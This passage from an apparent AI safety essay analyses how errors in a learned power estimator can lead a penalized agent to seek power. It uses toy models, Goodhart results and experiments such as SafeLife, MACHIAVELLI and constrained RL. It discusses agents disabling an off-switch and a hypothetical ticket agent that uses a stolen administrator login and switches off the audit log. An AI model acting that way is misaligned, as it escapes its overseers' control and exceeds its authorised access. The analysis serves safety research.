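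Much of the neural systems' advantage came from days when no record fell. For WeatherNext 2, those days accounted for 99% of the improvement at the level of the old record. Avoiding false alarms helps a forecaster, but accurate estimates matter most for a power penalty when power is actually high.

Both studies also found that rankings depend on which dataset is treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in one of the two standard weather reconstructions and 795,818 in the other, but only 317,268 appear in both.

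### How far the parallel extends to power

The weather results suggest that designers should check what an estimator learned to predict before blaming a lack of data. Suppose half of the logins that customers paste into tickets have expired and leave the agent with 3 bits of power, while the other half give it 8. If the estimator can't tell them apart, its best single estimate is 5.5 bits, which is right on average but too low for every working login. If it instead returned both values with their probabilities, designers could base the penalty on the higher one.

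An estimate that is too low may also still contain useful information. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) rescales each model's forecasts with the same statistical procedure, after which the neural models outperform the physics-based ones on record-breaking events. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) attributes most of the differences in rankings to miscalibration, since the models contain similar amounts of information about extremes. A power estimator could similarly rank the login above an ordinary account but give both figures on too narrow a scale. To correct the scale, designers need some cases in which they know the true power, and the logs lack these cases. The first study rescaled forecasts using the outcomes of the same events it evaluated, so its results show the most that a correction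 could achieve.

Checking an estimator only on cases that turned out to be extreme is also misleading. Even a perfect forecast of the average temperature will be too low on days chosen because they were hot, while a forecaster who always exaggerates will do well on them. Similarly, designers who test a power estimator only on administrator accounts would favour one that overstates power everywhere.

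A global weather model can learn from storms in one region to predict a record in another, an advantage that a power estimator may lack. Messori and colleagues describe two neural models that predicted the 2024 rainfall in Dubai up to eight days ahead, although the rainfall was about twice the regional maximum in their training data. They could probably do this because similar storms had occurred elsewhere. But when researchers removed all strong tropical cyclones from another model's training data, it predicted the strongest ones poorly. An estimator trained on logs from many companies, some of which gave their agents administrator access, would resemble the models that predicted the Dubai rainfall. If designers exclude all sessions with administrator access from the logs, their estimator is closer to the model trained without strong cyclones.

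Forecasters can also check a forecast against thermometer readings within days. Nothing measures an agent's power directly, so designers must check one estimate against another, and different measures of power can give different answers about which situations are extreme. A penalized agent also uses the power estimate to choose its next situation, whereas the weather doesn't respond to a forecast, so the forecast studies don't cover this kind of feedback.

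## How a link between reward and power changes the effect of errors

A penalized agent favours options whose power the estimator has understated, whether or not reward and power are linked. The link affects how much the estimator must understate a powerful option's power before the agent chooses it.

### The optimizer's curse

Q-learning overestimates values because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that the same bias affects anyone who always takes the best-looking option, which on average turns out worse than it looked. If the options are worth the same and the estimates are unbiased with normally distributed errors, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error for three options, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten, and 3.24 for 1,000. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online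 essay, quotes a figure of about 2 for 30 options.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the proof. Call the option with the highest estimate A and the option that is truly best B. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A's overestimate is at least as large as B's. B's overestimate averages zero because which option is truly best doesn't depend on the errors, so A's average overestimate cannot be negative.

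Like the overstatement in Q-learning, the curse weakens when the options' true values differ. Suppose the true values of three options are spaced one standard deviation of the error apart. The expected disappointment is then 0.54, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. With gaps of three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. Their original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 for the smaller gap, which made the curse seem to weaken faster than it does.

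Errors have the opposite effect on a penalized agent, because its score rises when the power estimate falls. If the agent knows its task reward exactly and only power is uncertain, it will tend to choose an option whose power the estimator has underestimated, even if overestimates are just as common.

That alone does not make the agent dangerous. If all its options give it the same power, the chosen option's penalty is too small, but any other choice would have given it just as much power. A problem arises when the errors are larger for the bad options than for the good ones. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an encyclopaedia entry on AI alignment, gives an example with five actions worth \$10 each, whose estimates have a standard deviation of \$2, and five that lose \$20 each, whose estimates have a standard deviation of \$100. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimate picks a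 losing one about 90% of the time.

The worse actions in this example have no advantages. They are chosen because their errors are more than three times the true gap of \$30. A power estimator may never be that inaccurate, but if powerful options also earn more reward, the gap is smaller and smaller errors are enough to make a worse action win.

### Model A: large errors on the powerful options only

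The two toy models below are made-up illustrations, not published results. In Model A, the agent has 100 ordinary options, each with a task value of 1 and a power of 1, and 10 powerful options, each with a task value of 3 and a power of 5. The penalty weight λ is 1, so the correct scores are $1-1=0$ for ordinary options and $3-5=-2$ for powerful ones, and an agent with perfect estimates always picks an ordinary option. Each power estimate has an unbiased, normally distributed error, and the table gives the standard deviation of that error for each kind of option.

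| Error spread, ordinary options | Error spread, powerful options | Value of a powerful option | Chance that the agent picks a powerful option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 3 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 16% |

The 75% figure comes from comparing the powerful options with the best-looking ordinary one. The highest of 100 normal draws lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the best-looking ordinary option scores about 0.25. A powerful option scores higher if its estimated power is below 2.75, which is 2.25, or 1.125 standard deviations, below its true power. Each powerful option has a 13% chance of such an error, so the chance that at least one of the ten has it is $1-0.87^{10}$, or 75%.

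Without the link, the powerful options would be worth 1, like the ordinary ones. The estimate for a powerful option would have to be 4.25 too low before the agent picked it. Each powerful option has a 1.7% chance of an error that large, and the chance that at least one of the ten has one is 16%. So uneven errors are a danger even without a link. With the link, an error about half as large is enough, and the agent picks a powerful option almost five times as often.

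When the errors are large for all options, the agent rarely picks a powerful one, because errors raise the top score among the 100 ordinary options to about 5. If designers then collect more logs of ordinary work and shrink the errors on ordinary options from 2 to 0.1, the estimator's average error falls, but the chance that the agent picks a powerful option rises from 0.5% to 75%. Adding the kind of data that is easiest to collect can therefore make the penalized agent more dangerous.

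Raising the penalty weight λ helps only up to a point, because λ multiplies the errors along with the true power. At λ = 2, the chance is 41%. As λ grows further, the task reward matters less and less, and the chance falls toward 16% but never below it. This is the same figure as without the link.

The 75% figure also depends on the ten errors being independent. Smith and Winkler point out that estimates often share components and that shared errors reduce the disappointment. If the estimator treats all ten powerful options as the same kind of thing and makes the same error on each, the chance falls to 13%.

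*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with much the same structure. A language model can give three answers to a prompt, and it gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The answers' true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a learned reward rates them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Weighted by how often the model gives each answer, reward and quality have a correlation of 0.88. Yet the worst answer has the highest reward, and training moves the model toward it. A power estimator could likewise be accurate across a year of logs but wrong about the one option the agent ends up choosing.

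### Model B: estimates that shrink differences in power

Model A has random errors, while Model B has systematic ones, like those of networks that drift toward an average answer. The agent has many options whose task value $V$ and power $P$ both follow a standard normal distribution. The correlation between $V$ and $P$ is ρ, the link between reward and power. The estimate of power is $bP$, which is exact at $b=1$ and 70% of the way from $P$ to the average of 0 at $b=0.3$.

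An option's score is $S=V-\lambda bP$. Its covariance with power and its variance are

$$\text{Cov}(P,S)=\rho-\lambda b,\qquad \text{Var}(S)=1+\lambda^2b^2-2\lambda b\rho.$$

Because everything is normally distributed, an option with score $s$ has an expected power of $s$ times the covariance divided by the variance. The highest of $n$ scores lies on average $m_n$ standard deviations above the mean, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws (3.24 for 1,000). The expected power of the chosen option is therefore

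$$\mathbb{E}[P_{\text{chosen}}]=m_n\,\frac{\rho-\lambda b}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2b^2-2\lambda b\rho}}.$$

Everything except $\rho-\lambda b$ is positive, so the result has the same sign as that difference. The task reward pulls the choice toward power with strength $\rho$, and the penalty pushes it away with strength $\lambda b$. The table gives the expected power, in standard deviations from the average, of the best-scoring of 1,000 options at λ = 1.

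| Estimate as a share of true power ($b$) | No link (ρ = 0) | Weak link (ρ = 0.3) | Strong link (ρ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.29 | −1.92 | −1.45 |
| 0.8 | −2.02 | −1.50 | −0.79 |
| 0.6 | −1.67 | −0.97 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.93 | 0 | +1.14 |
| 0 | 0 | +0.97 | +1.94 |

Without a link between reward and power, the penalty weakens as the estimate shrinks, but the agent still ends up with less power than average as long as $b$ is above zero. With ρ = 0.6, the penalty stops working at $b=0.6$, and below that the agent seeks high power despite being penalized for it. The link also increases the effect of small errors. A drop in $b$ from 1 to 0.8 raises the chosen option's power by 0.27 without the link and by 0.66 with ρ = 0.6.

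If the link is negative, as it was for the ticket agent on an eight-hour shift, the task reward keeps the agent away from power even at $b=0$.

Random errors that are independent of value and power do not reverse the penalty. If the estimate is $bP$ plus noise with standard deviation σ, the covariance stays at $\rho-\lambda b$ and the variance rises by $\lambda^2\sigma^2$. For ρ = 0.6 and $b=1$, the chosen option's power moves from −1.45 without noise to −0.97 at σ = 1 and −0.41 at σ = 3. More noise brings the power closer to zero but never past it. Arbital credits Scott Garrabrant with a similar observation that if two normally distributed quantities are positively correlated and we can see only one, choosing the highest value of the one we see is still the best way to get a high value of the other. In Model A, noise does lead the agent to power, because the noise there is larger on the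 powerful options.

An estimator can have $b$ below 1 without being biased in the usual sense. Suppose it makes the best possible guess from observations that account for only 30% of the variation in power. Power then equals the estimate on average, but the estimates vary less than true power. Here $b$ is 0.3, and the best of 1,000 options at ρ = 0.6 has a power of about +1.0. The estimator that couldn't tell expired logins from working ones makes this kind of error.

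At ρ = 0.6 and $b=0.3$, the agent still makes a fairly good choice by the designers' own formula, despite the reversal. The chosen option has an average value of 3.11 and an average power of 1.14, so its correct score is 1.97, compared with 2.90 for the option that an agent with exact estimates would choose and 0 for an average option. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies normally distributed goals and errors that may be correlated, as they are here. It classifies this kind of outcome as benign because the true goal keeps rising as the agent optimizes harder.

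Model B is therefore alarming only if the formula understates the harm of high power. It plausibly does, since designers use a linear penalty for convenience. An agent with somewhat more power than usual may do no harm, while one that can switch off the audit log may do more harm than any number of resolved tickets could offset.

### An estimate that stops rising

In Model B the estimate is too low by the same proportion at every level. To model a contrastive estimate with a ceiling instead, keep ρ = 0.6 and λ = 1, and suppose the estimate is correct up to a power of 1 and stays at 1 for anything higher. A typical option of power $p$ has a value of $0.6p$, so its score is

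$$0.6p-p=-0.4p\ \text{ for } p\le1,\qquad 0.6p-1\ \text{ for } p>1.$$

A typical option's score falls to a low of −0.4 as power rises to 1, then climbs again because extra power beyond the ceiling adds no penalty but still earns reward. A typical option of power 3 scores $1.8-1=0.8$, the same as one of power −2. Without the link, a typical option earns 0 reward whatever its power, so its score stays at −1 beyond the ceiling.

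If very weak and very powerful options are equally available, the ceiling does limited harm. Among 1,000 options from the same normal distribution, the selected option lies above the ceiling about 8% of the time with ρ = 0.6, and almost never with ρ = 0. Very weak options are usually selected because the penalty still falls at the full rate as power decreases.

But low and high power are rarely equally available, because an agent cannot have less than zero bits of power and nothing comparable limits it from above. Suppose an agent's options average 3 bits with a standard deviation of 2 bits. No option can lie more than 1.5 standard deviations below the average, where a typical option scores 0.6. Typical options score higher than that when they are more than 2.67 standard deviations above the average, or above about 8.3 bits. The ceiling is harmless unless the agent encounters such an option,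 in which case the penalty gives it no reason to stop at 8.3 bits rather than 12.

### When a few errors are enormous

Normally distributed errors are extremely unlikely to fall far from the average. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of fortunes or financial losses, a single extreme draw can be larger than all the others combined. Results on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it, depend heavily on whether the errors are heavy-tailed.

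To apply them to a power penalty, write the agent's score as the correct score plus an error:

$$R-\lambda\hat P=(R-\lambda P)+\lambda(P-\hat P).$$

The last term is λ times the understatement of power. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) adds an independent error of this kind to a goal and analyses how the goal's expected value changes when an optimizer accepts only options whose sum exceeds a rising threshold. If the error is light-tailed and the goal has no upper limit, the expected value rises without limit. If the error has a much heavier tail than the goal, the expected value falls back to its average before selection, because a very high sum then nearly always comes from an extreme error and gives no information about the goal.

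A penalized agent with independent, heavy-tailed errors would end up with an option of average power. Neither the penalty nor the task reward would have any effect, so the agent would also do its task poorly. Independent errors, however large, don't push it toward more power than average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top-scoring options, so further optimization does harm. They estimate that if the overall correlation is 0.9, selecting less than roughly the top half can be counterproductive, and that selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Picking the best of 1,000 options is stricter still, since it selects the top 0.1%. But when errors are normally distributed, the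 correlation among the top options fades so slowly that they call the effect very weak.

Heavy-tailed errors may not be the main problem for power penalties. Power, measured in bits, cannot be negative. If the estimate can't be negative either, the score can never exceed the task reward, because understating power can at most cancel the penalty. Extreme errors can then raise an option to the top only if it earns high task reward, and whether such options are also powerful depends on the link between reward and power. An estimator that can return unbounded negative numbers, such as a difference between two raw network scores, lacks this protection unless designers replace negative estimates with zero.

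Errors that depend on the option are more worrying than heavy tails. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the goal is standard normal and the error is unbiased and light-tailed, but it occurs only when the goal is between −1 and 1. Choosing the option with the highest sum of goal and error then yields one in that range, because only those options can have an error that raises their sum. (The expected goal approaches 1, the upper edge of the range, rather than 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, but it stops improving in either case.) Model A has the same problem. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, heavy-tailed errors are largest when the goal is low, and the expected goal falls toward its minimum as optimization increases.

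Kwa and colleagues also tested whether errors are heavy-tailed in practice. They ran two reward models, networks that score a language model's answers, on tens of thousands of texts and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. If the errors were also independent of the answers' true quality, stronger optimization should not have hurt performance. But earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues had found that it does, and Kwa and colleagues suggest this is because the errors depend on true quality. None of these studies measured the errors of a power estimator, but there is a clear reason to expect an estimator trained on ordinary logs to make larger errors on powerful options, so dependence is the more natural assumption.

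Penalizing departures from the behaviour in the logs, where the estimator is accurate, may not prevent these problems. Developers of language models do something similar when they limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy-tailed rewards, a tiny departure can be enough to earn an arbitrarily high reward. If an outcome has an estimated reward of a million, an agent that makes it happen once in a million attempts adds 1 to its average reward and otherwise behaves as before. Such a limit works better with light-tailed errors, because no outcome then has a high enough estimated reward to raise the average much when it happens so rarely.

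### From one choice to many steps

In both toy models the agent chooses once. A reinforcement-learning agent chooses at every step, and its choices affect which options it has later. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard way to treat the whole sequence as a single choice. It describes each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The policy's expected return is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by their rewards. The frequencies that an agent can achieve form a many-sided solid, a polytope, whose corners correspond to policies that never act at random. The best policy corresponds to the point of the solid furthest in the direction of the reward.

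A penalty attached to states and actions changes the direction in which the agent optimizes. An estimation error changes it again, so the agent follows the estimated direction rather than the correct one its designers care about. If the angle between the two is less than 90 degrees, an agent that starts inside the solid raises both its estimated and correct scores at first. Once it reaches a face of the solid, it can continue only along the surface, where it may still raise the estimated score while lowering the correct one.

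Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimizing a proxy first raises the true return and then lowers it. In small gridworlds, random environments and branching trees, they mixed a randomly generated true reward with another random reward to create proxies, then optimized each proxy with increasing pressure. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure depends on how they mixed the proxies, and none of the proxies was a learned power penalty, so it is not an estimate of how often such a penalty would fail. They also report that the drop is less severe for agents that care mostly about immediate reward. The link between reward and power is also weaker for these agents, so two separate effects make short-sighted agents safer.

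They also propose stopping the optimization before any true reward within a given angle of the proxy could start to fall. Stopping early prevented the drop in every experiment, but the agents lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The method also needs an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, which designers of a power penalty would have to find without knowing the true power of unfamiliar states.

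If each policy counts as an option, ten states and five actions give almost ten million options, even counting only policies that never act at random. In Model B, going from 1,000 to a million independent options raises $m_n$ from 3.24 to 4.86. With ρ = 0.6 and exact estimates, the chosen option's power falls from −1.45 to −2.17, while with $b=0.3$ it rises from 1.14 to 1.71. Searching more options therefore strengthens the penalty's effect, whether the penalty lowers power as intended or raises it.

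This is a milder version of a claim in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). The paper argues that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy reward will cause a catastrophe unless designers specify the reward with an astronomical amount of information. But for any amount of information, some proxy lets a sufficiently limited agent improve on present performance. Capability does not change the sign of the result in Model B, but it can in the model with a ceiling on the estimate, because a more capable agent may be the first to reach an option above 8.3 bits.

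Errors could also cancel over repeated choices, but only if they varied from step to step. Suppose an agent in Model A has to keep its chosen option for 100 steps and receives a penalty at each one. A powerful option's correct total is then 200 below an ordinary option's. If each step had an independent error, the total error would have a standard deviation of only 20, and a powerful option would almost never win. But a trained network returns the same estimate every time it receives the same input. If it estimates the ticket agent's login at 4 bits on Monday, it does so again on Tuesday. The errors therefore add up as fast as the penalties, and a powerful option's chance of winning stays at 75%.

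### What the models leave out

Both models treat the penalty weight λ as given, but designers choose it. In Model B, the penalty reverses when $b<\rho/\lambda$. At ρ = 0.6, raising λ from 1 to 2 means the estimate has to fall below 30% of true power, instead of 60%, for this to happen. A larger weight can always offset a uniform underestimate as long as $b$ is above zero, unlike the random errors in Model A.

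The larger weight lowers task value wherever the estimate is right. With exact estimates, the chosen option has a task value of 1.45 at λ = 1 but −0.40 at λ = 2, which is below that of an average option. A real estimator is likely to be nearly exact for ordinary options and too low for powerful ones, so no single weight suits both. If designers raise λ until the administrator login is safe, the ticket agent may log off instead of answering tickets.

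Model B also assumes that value rises with power at the same rate everywhere. The ticket agent's options violate this assumption, since the 10-bit option resolves fewer tickets than the 8-bit login. The rate could also be higher among the most powerful options, as Tarsney's argument about nearly absolute power suggests. Reward and power could then be uncorrelated among an agent's ordinary options but strongly correlated among its most powerful ones, so ρ measured on the ordinary options is a weak guide to ρ among the powerful ones.

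*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers can never find in advance the point at which optimizing a proxy becomes harmful, because they cannot write down the true goal to compare the proxy with. It concludes that general-purpose systems need a limit on optimization. The argument relies on theorems about particular distributions, and even if the harmful case cannot be ruled out, treating it as the plausible default is open to dispute. A power penalty is also a narrower problem than human preferences as a whole, because power has a definition that programs can compute exactly in small environments. In Model B the breaking point is $b=\rho/\lambda$. To use that formula, though, designers need to know $b$ for the powerful options, for which they have the least data.

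## What happened when agents were trained against learned penalties

The two toy models assume the size and location of an estimator's errors. In two lines of experiments, researchers trained agents against penalties that networks had learned, so the errors came from training. One applied AUP to the video game SafeLife. The other, constrained reinforcement learning, uses learned estimates of cost instead of power.

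### AUP in SafeLife

SafeLife takes its rules from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy the cells next to it. Wainwright and Eckersley introduced the game in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which reports that agents trained only on reward performed well but caused large side effects.

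In 2020, Turner and colleagues rewarded agents for placing grey cells in marked squares or for removing red cells. The levels also contained green patterns that did not affect the reward. The researchers measured side effects as the distance between the final arrangement of green cells and the arrangement that would have resulted without the agent. Disturbing one pattern typically added 4 points to this measure.

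Training had three stages. First, the agent acted at random for 100,000 steps, and a network learned to compress each screen into a single number. That number served as the only auxiliary reward, so it was not designed to relate to the task or to the green cells. For the next million steps, a second network learned the value of each action under the auxiliary reward. Turner and colleagues then froze this network and trained the policy for 3.9 million steps on the penalized reward, while raising λ steadily from 0.001 to 0.1. They started low because an agent that faces a heavy penalty too early avoids it by doing nothing.

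The table compares the result with an agent that the same algorithm trained on task reward alone.

| Task | Task reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Place grey cells, simplest levels | higher | 28% |
| Place grey cells among more green patterns | lower | 63% |
| Place grey cells while random spawners add yellow cells | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% |

The best result came from the only task on which Turner and colleagues had tuned their settings. When they later varied the settings on that task, the default earned 98% of the unpenalized agent's reward with just over half of its side effects, a much weaker result than the original 28%. They generated the levels at random, and their data suggest that the results depend on which levels came up. They also tested each agent on the levels it had trained on.

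One penalty was roughly the number of cells that differed from the start of the level, so it needed no learning. It reduced side effects more than AUP did on two of the tasks, but agents trained with it earned less reward, and usually none when spawners kept changing the grid.

Turner and colleagues also compressed the screen into 4, 16 or 64 numbers and used random combinations of them as the auxiliary reward. Rewards built from more numbers were harder for the value network to learn, and in most settings, agents trained with them caused more side effects. Even the worst version caused fewer than the unpenalized agent, which is consistent with estimation errors that weaken the penalty without reversing it. But Turner and colleagues did not compare the network's values with correct ones, so we can't tell whether the harder rewards led to underestimates.

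A larger penalty weight made the agents more conservative at λ = 0.5, and at higher values they stopped moving altogether.

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reproduces the text of the original study. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) tests agents on SafeLife levels they had not seen in training, but it uses a different method. In SARL, a separate safety agent learns directly from the game's own side-effect scores.

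### Tasks with little power to gain

The SafeLife result is good evidence that a learned AUP penalty can reduce damage, but it doesn't test whether the penalty can restrain power-seeking. The agent has no keys, tools or permissions to collect, and apart from opening the exit to a level, it gains no new abilities as it plays. The task reward therefore gives it hardly any reason to seek power. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns lowers the attainable utility of many reward functions at once. If so, the penalty worked mainly by discouraging losses of attainable utility, whereas the ticket agent's login would increase it.

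In the gridworlds of *Conservative Agency*, finishing the task reduces the agent's power, so the link between task reward and power is negative. Reaching the goal ends the game, and the agent can then earn no auxiliary reward. The 2019 version of AUP divides the penalty by the total value of doing nothing, so the penalty for reaching the goal is exactly λ. The agent earns 1 for the goal and is left with $1-\lambda$ after the penalty, or 0.33 at the default weight of 0.67. If λ is above 1, it never finishes.

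One of those gridworlds did reward the agent for gaining power. The game ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off-switch, so the agent can reach its goal only by disabling the switch. Turner and colleagues counted disabling the switch as a side effect, so the best possible outcome was to leave the task unfinished. The agent that learned its action values by trial and error failed this test.

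The penalty's definition caused the failure, and exact values would have produced it too. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is Turner's survival reward, which gives 1 per step. At $\gamma=0.996$, running forever is worth 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. The difference is only 1, whereas comparing with being shut down would give 250. Dividing by 249 and multiplying by the weight of 0.67 gives a penalty of 0.003 for disabling the switch, while the reward for reaching the goal is 0.33. The values cancelled in the same way for the ticket that stayed on the screen. Turner and colleagues suggest using a model to look several steps ahead, so that the penalty compares a running agent with one that has been off for a while.

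### A learned power penalty in text games

The MACHIAVELLI games come closer to testing the worry, because people annotated every action for its effects on the player's power. The annotations count physical energy, money, influence on others' well-being and social standing. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares several agents on ten of the games. One, designed by Pan and colleagues, has an "artificial conscience", a classifier that predicts whether an action is harmful or seeks power. During training, the agent's value for an action falls by a fixed amount if the classifier's score for that action is above a threshold.

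Mujtaba and colleagues' own method leaves the trained agent unchanged and, during play, mixes the agent's action probabilities with those from classifiers that disfavour power. The figures for their method are averages over agents steered on different attributes. Power is measured relative to an agent that acts at random.

| Agent | Power (random = 100) | Game points |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 12.0 |
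| Trained on reward only | 164 | 29.7 |
| Trained with the penalty | 106 | 27.7 |
| Reward-trained, half steered by classifiers | 96 | 15.6 |
| Reward-trained, fully steered by classifiers | 88 | 11.9 |

Training on reward alone raised both points and power, consistent with the first premise. But adding the penalty removed about 90% of the extra power and only 7% of the agent's points. Most of that power was therefore unnecessary for scoring, and the best plans with little power were nearly as good as the best plans overall. Steering the finished agent reduced its points by almost half, perhaps because it had never learned other ways to score.

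These averages could still hide the failure at issue. A fixed-size penalty is the same for an action that makes the player ruler of a kingdom as for one that earns a few coins. The classifiers in Mujtaba and colleagues' method also detect only about 90% of the actions that have a given attribute, averaged across attributes. Suppose a classifier with this detection rate judges 100 tempting actions that increase power, and the penalty deters the agent from every action the classifier flags. The agent then takes the 10 that the classifier missed, so the classifier is wrong about all the power-increasing actions the agent takes, even though it is wrong about only 10% of those available.

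Mujtaba and colleagues trained their classifiers on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, although power-seeking actions are the minority. Designers can balance data this way when someone has labelled the rare cases, but rebalancing cannot help with cases that are missing from the data.

### Costs that look too low

In constrained reinforcement learning, designers attach a cost to unwanted events, such as a robot entering a hazardous area, and limit the average total cost per episode. Many methods maximize reward minus λ times cost, and raise λ while the cost is above the limit. To predict which actions will lead to costs later, the agent trains a cost critic, a network that estimates total future cost. A constrained agent therefore resembles a penalized agent, with the cost critic in place of the power estimator.

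Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, found that these critics underestimate costs. (A different Gao led the experiments with reward models.) When the agent is over its cost limit, some methods move each estimate toward the immediate cost plus γ times the lowest estimated cost among the next actions. The lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low, just as the highest tends to be too high in Q-learning, and later updates pass the error back to earlier states.

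CPO and PID Lagrangian, the two standard methods that Gao and colleagues examined, shift the policy in small steps toward actions with lower estimated costs, rather than explicitly taking a minimum. This favours actions whose cost the critic has understated. The proof that this leads to underestimation assumes that the critic doesn't already overstate costs, so the measurements are stronger evidence than the proof. Gao and colleagues ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes and subtracted the average discounted cost from the critic's estimate. They graphed this difference over the course of training, and both methods consistently underestimated costs across several environments.

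After each round of training, the agent collected new episodes with its latest policy and the critics learned from them, so the critics had relevant data. Underestimation can therefore arise even in situations that the agent visits all the time, because the agent keeps choosing actions based on the estimates.

Gao and colleagues describe a problem similar to the one feared with power penalties. They write that high-cost states "may appear deceptively safe", and that potentially high rewards then attract the agent to them. Some of their tasks link reward and cost by design. In the running tasks, for example, the agent earns reward for moving forward but must stay under a speed limit. Gao and colleagues did not run the same tasks without this link, so the experiments don't measure how much it contributes to the problem.

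### Correcting the critic with a memory

Gao and colleagues' correction, MICE, stores states in which the agent recently incurred a cost. For each new state, it finds the ten most similar stored states and adds an extra cost of

$$c^I=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\xi}{l_i^2+\xi}},\qquad \xi=0.001,$$

where $l_i$ is the distance to stored state $i$ in a compressed representation. An identical state contributes 1 to the sum, and a state at distance 0.1 contributes only 0.09, so the extra cost applies almost entirely to close matches. MICE multiplies it by a factor that rises when the critic's estimate is below the costs observed in sampled episodes and falls when it is above them. The factor also shrinks over time, so that the extra cost eventually disappears.

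Gao and colleagues trained agents on four navigation tasks and four running tasks, with six runs of 10 million steps on each task and a cost limit of 25. With MICE, the critic's error approached zero, and agents went over the limit much less often on the navigation tasks and never on the running tasks. They earned rewards similar to or higher than those of agents trained with most other methods.

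Gao and colleagues also tried simpler corrections on some of the tasks. Adding a constant of 3, 5 or 15 in place of the memory-based cost reduced reward, and agents broke the limit more often with 5 than with 3. Raising every estimate equally is therefore not a reliable substitute for raising the estimates that are too low. Training two critics and using the higher estimate reduced the bias but did not remove it. Gao and colleagues attribute the remaining bias to correlation between the critics' errors.

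### A penalty weight that reacts too slowly

Underestimated costs may not explain all the violations. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, blame a delay in adjusting the penalty weight, λ. Many methods raise λ a little after each round in which costs exceed the limit, so the agent can break the limit for many rounds before λ is large enough. λ may then rise too far, making the agent too cautious. CSPO adds a push toward lower cost only during violations, scaled by how strongly a change in the policy affects the cost.

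The table gives average return and cost at the end of training for CSPO and the two methods that Gao and colleagues examined. Belouadah and colleagues also used a limit of 25.

| Navigation task | CPO (return / cost) | PID Lagrangian (return / cost) | CSPO (return / cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 0.85 / 33.3 | −1.36 / 32.7 | 0.70 / 23.4 |
| CarGoal | 26.67 / 27.4 | 6.23 / 24.6 | 27.11 / 24.0 |
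| PointButton | 7.02 / 25.0 | 1.39 / 24.0 | 10.15 / 24.4 |
| PointGoal | 22.58 / 26.9 | 6.36 / 25.1 | 23.79 / 23.7 |

CSPO stayed under the limit on all four tasks without correcting the cost critic, so a biased critic doesn't always lead to violations. But the comparison leaves out MICE and doesn't measure the critics' errors. The extra push may have worked partly by making up for costs that the critic underestimated.

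CSPO and the methods it builds on can compensate in this way because they measure the actual cost of each episode. If episodes average a cost of 30, λ rises, regardless of what the critic estimated. An agent with a fixed λ and a learned power estimate has no such measurement to correct it.

### Which errors correct themselves

An agent that learns from its own experience corrects its penalty estimates only for the options it tries. If the critic underestimates the penalty for an option, the agent tries it, receives the true penalty and raises the estimate. The agent avoids options whose penalties the critic overestimates, so it collects no data to correct those estimates. The remaining errors are therefore mostly overestimates, which make the agent too cautious.

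This process would make learned penalties fairly safe in the long run if the agent could recover from every visit. Suppose an agent has access to 20 unfamiliar powerful options, and the estimator understates the penalty for ten of them by enough to make them attractive. The agent tries each of those ten once, and the estimator learns from the visits. If each visit has a 5% chance of doing something irreversible, the chance that at least one does is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

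In the navigation tasks, an agent that enters a hazard incurs a cost but can carry on, and a cost limit of 25 lets it do so regularly. MICE needs the first visit to a hazard, because its memory contains only costly states the agent has already reached. Its proof of convergence also assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, which is impossible if some actions can be taken only once. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing datasets in areas such as driving, where unsafe experience is too expensive to collect. For a power penalty, that would require data from sessions with administrator access, which designers have reasons to withhold.

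Suppose the company retrains the ticket agent's power estimator every night. The agent finds the login at 9 a.m., the estimator rates it at 4 bits, and the agent uses it until the evening. If the new estimate is close to 8 bits, the agent returns to the ordinary route the next day, and the error has led to one day of unauthorized access. But if the agent switched off the audit log on the first day, the estimator has no record of what the login allows. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues froze the value network before training the policy, so the estimator could not have corrected an underestimate even after the agent visited the state.

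### How power differs from cost

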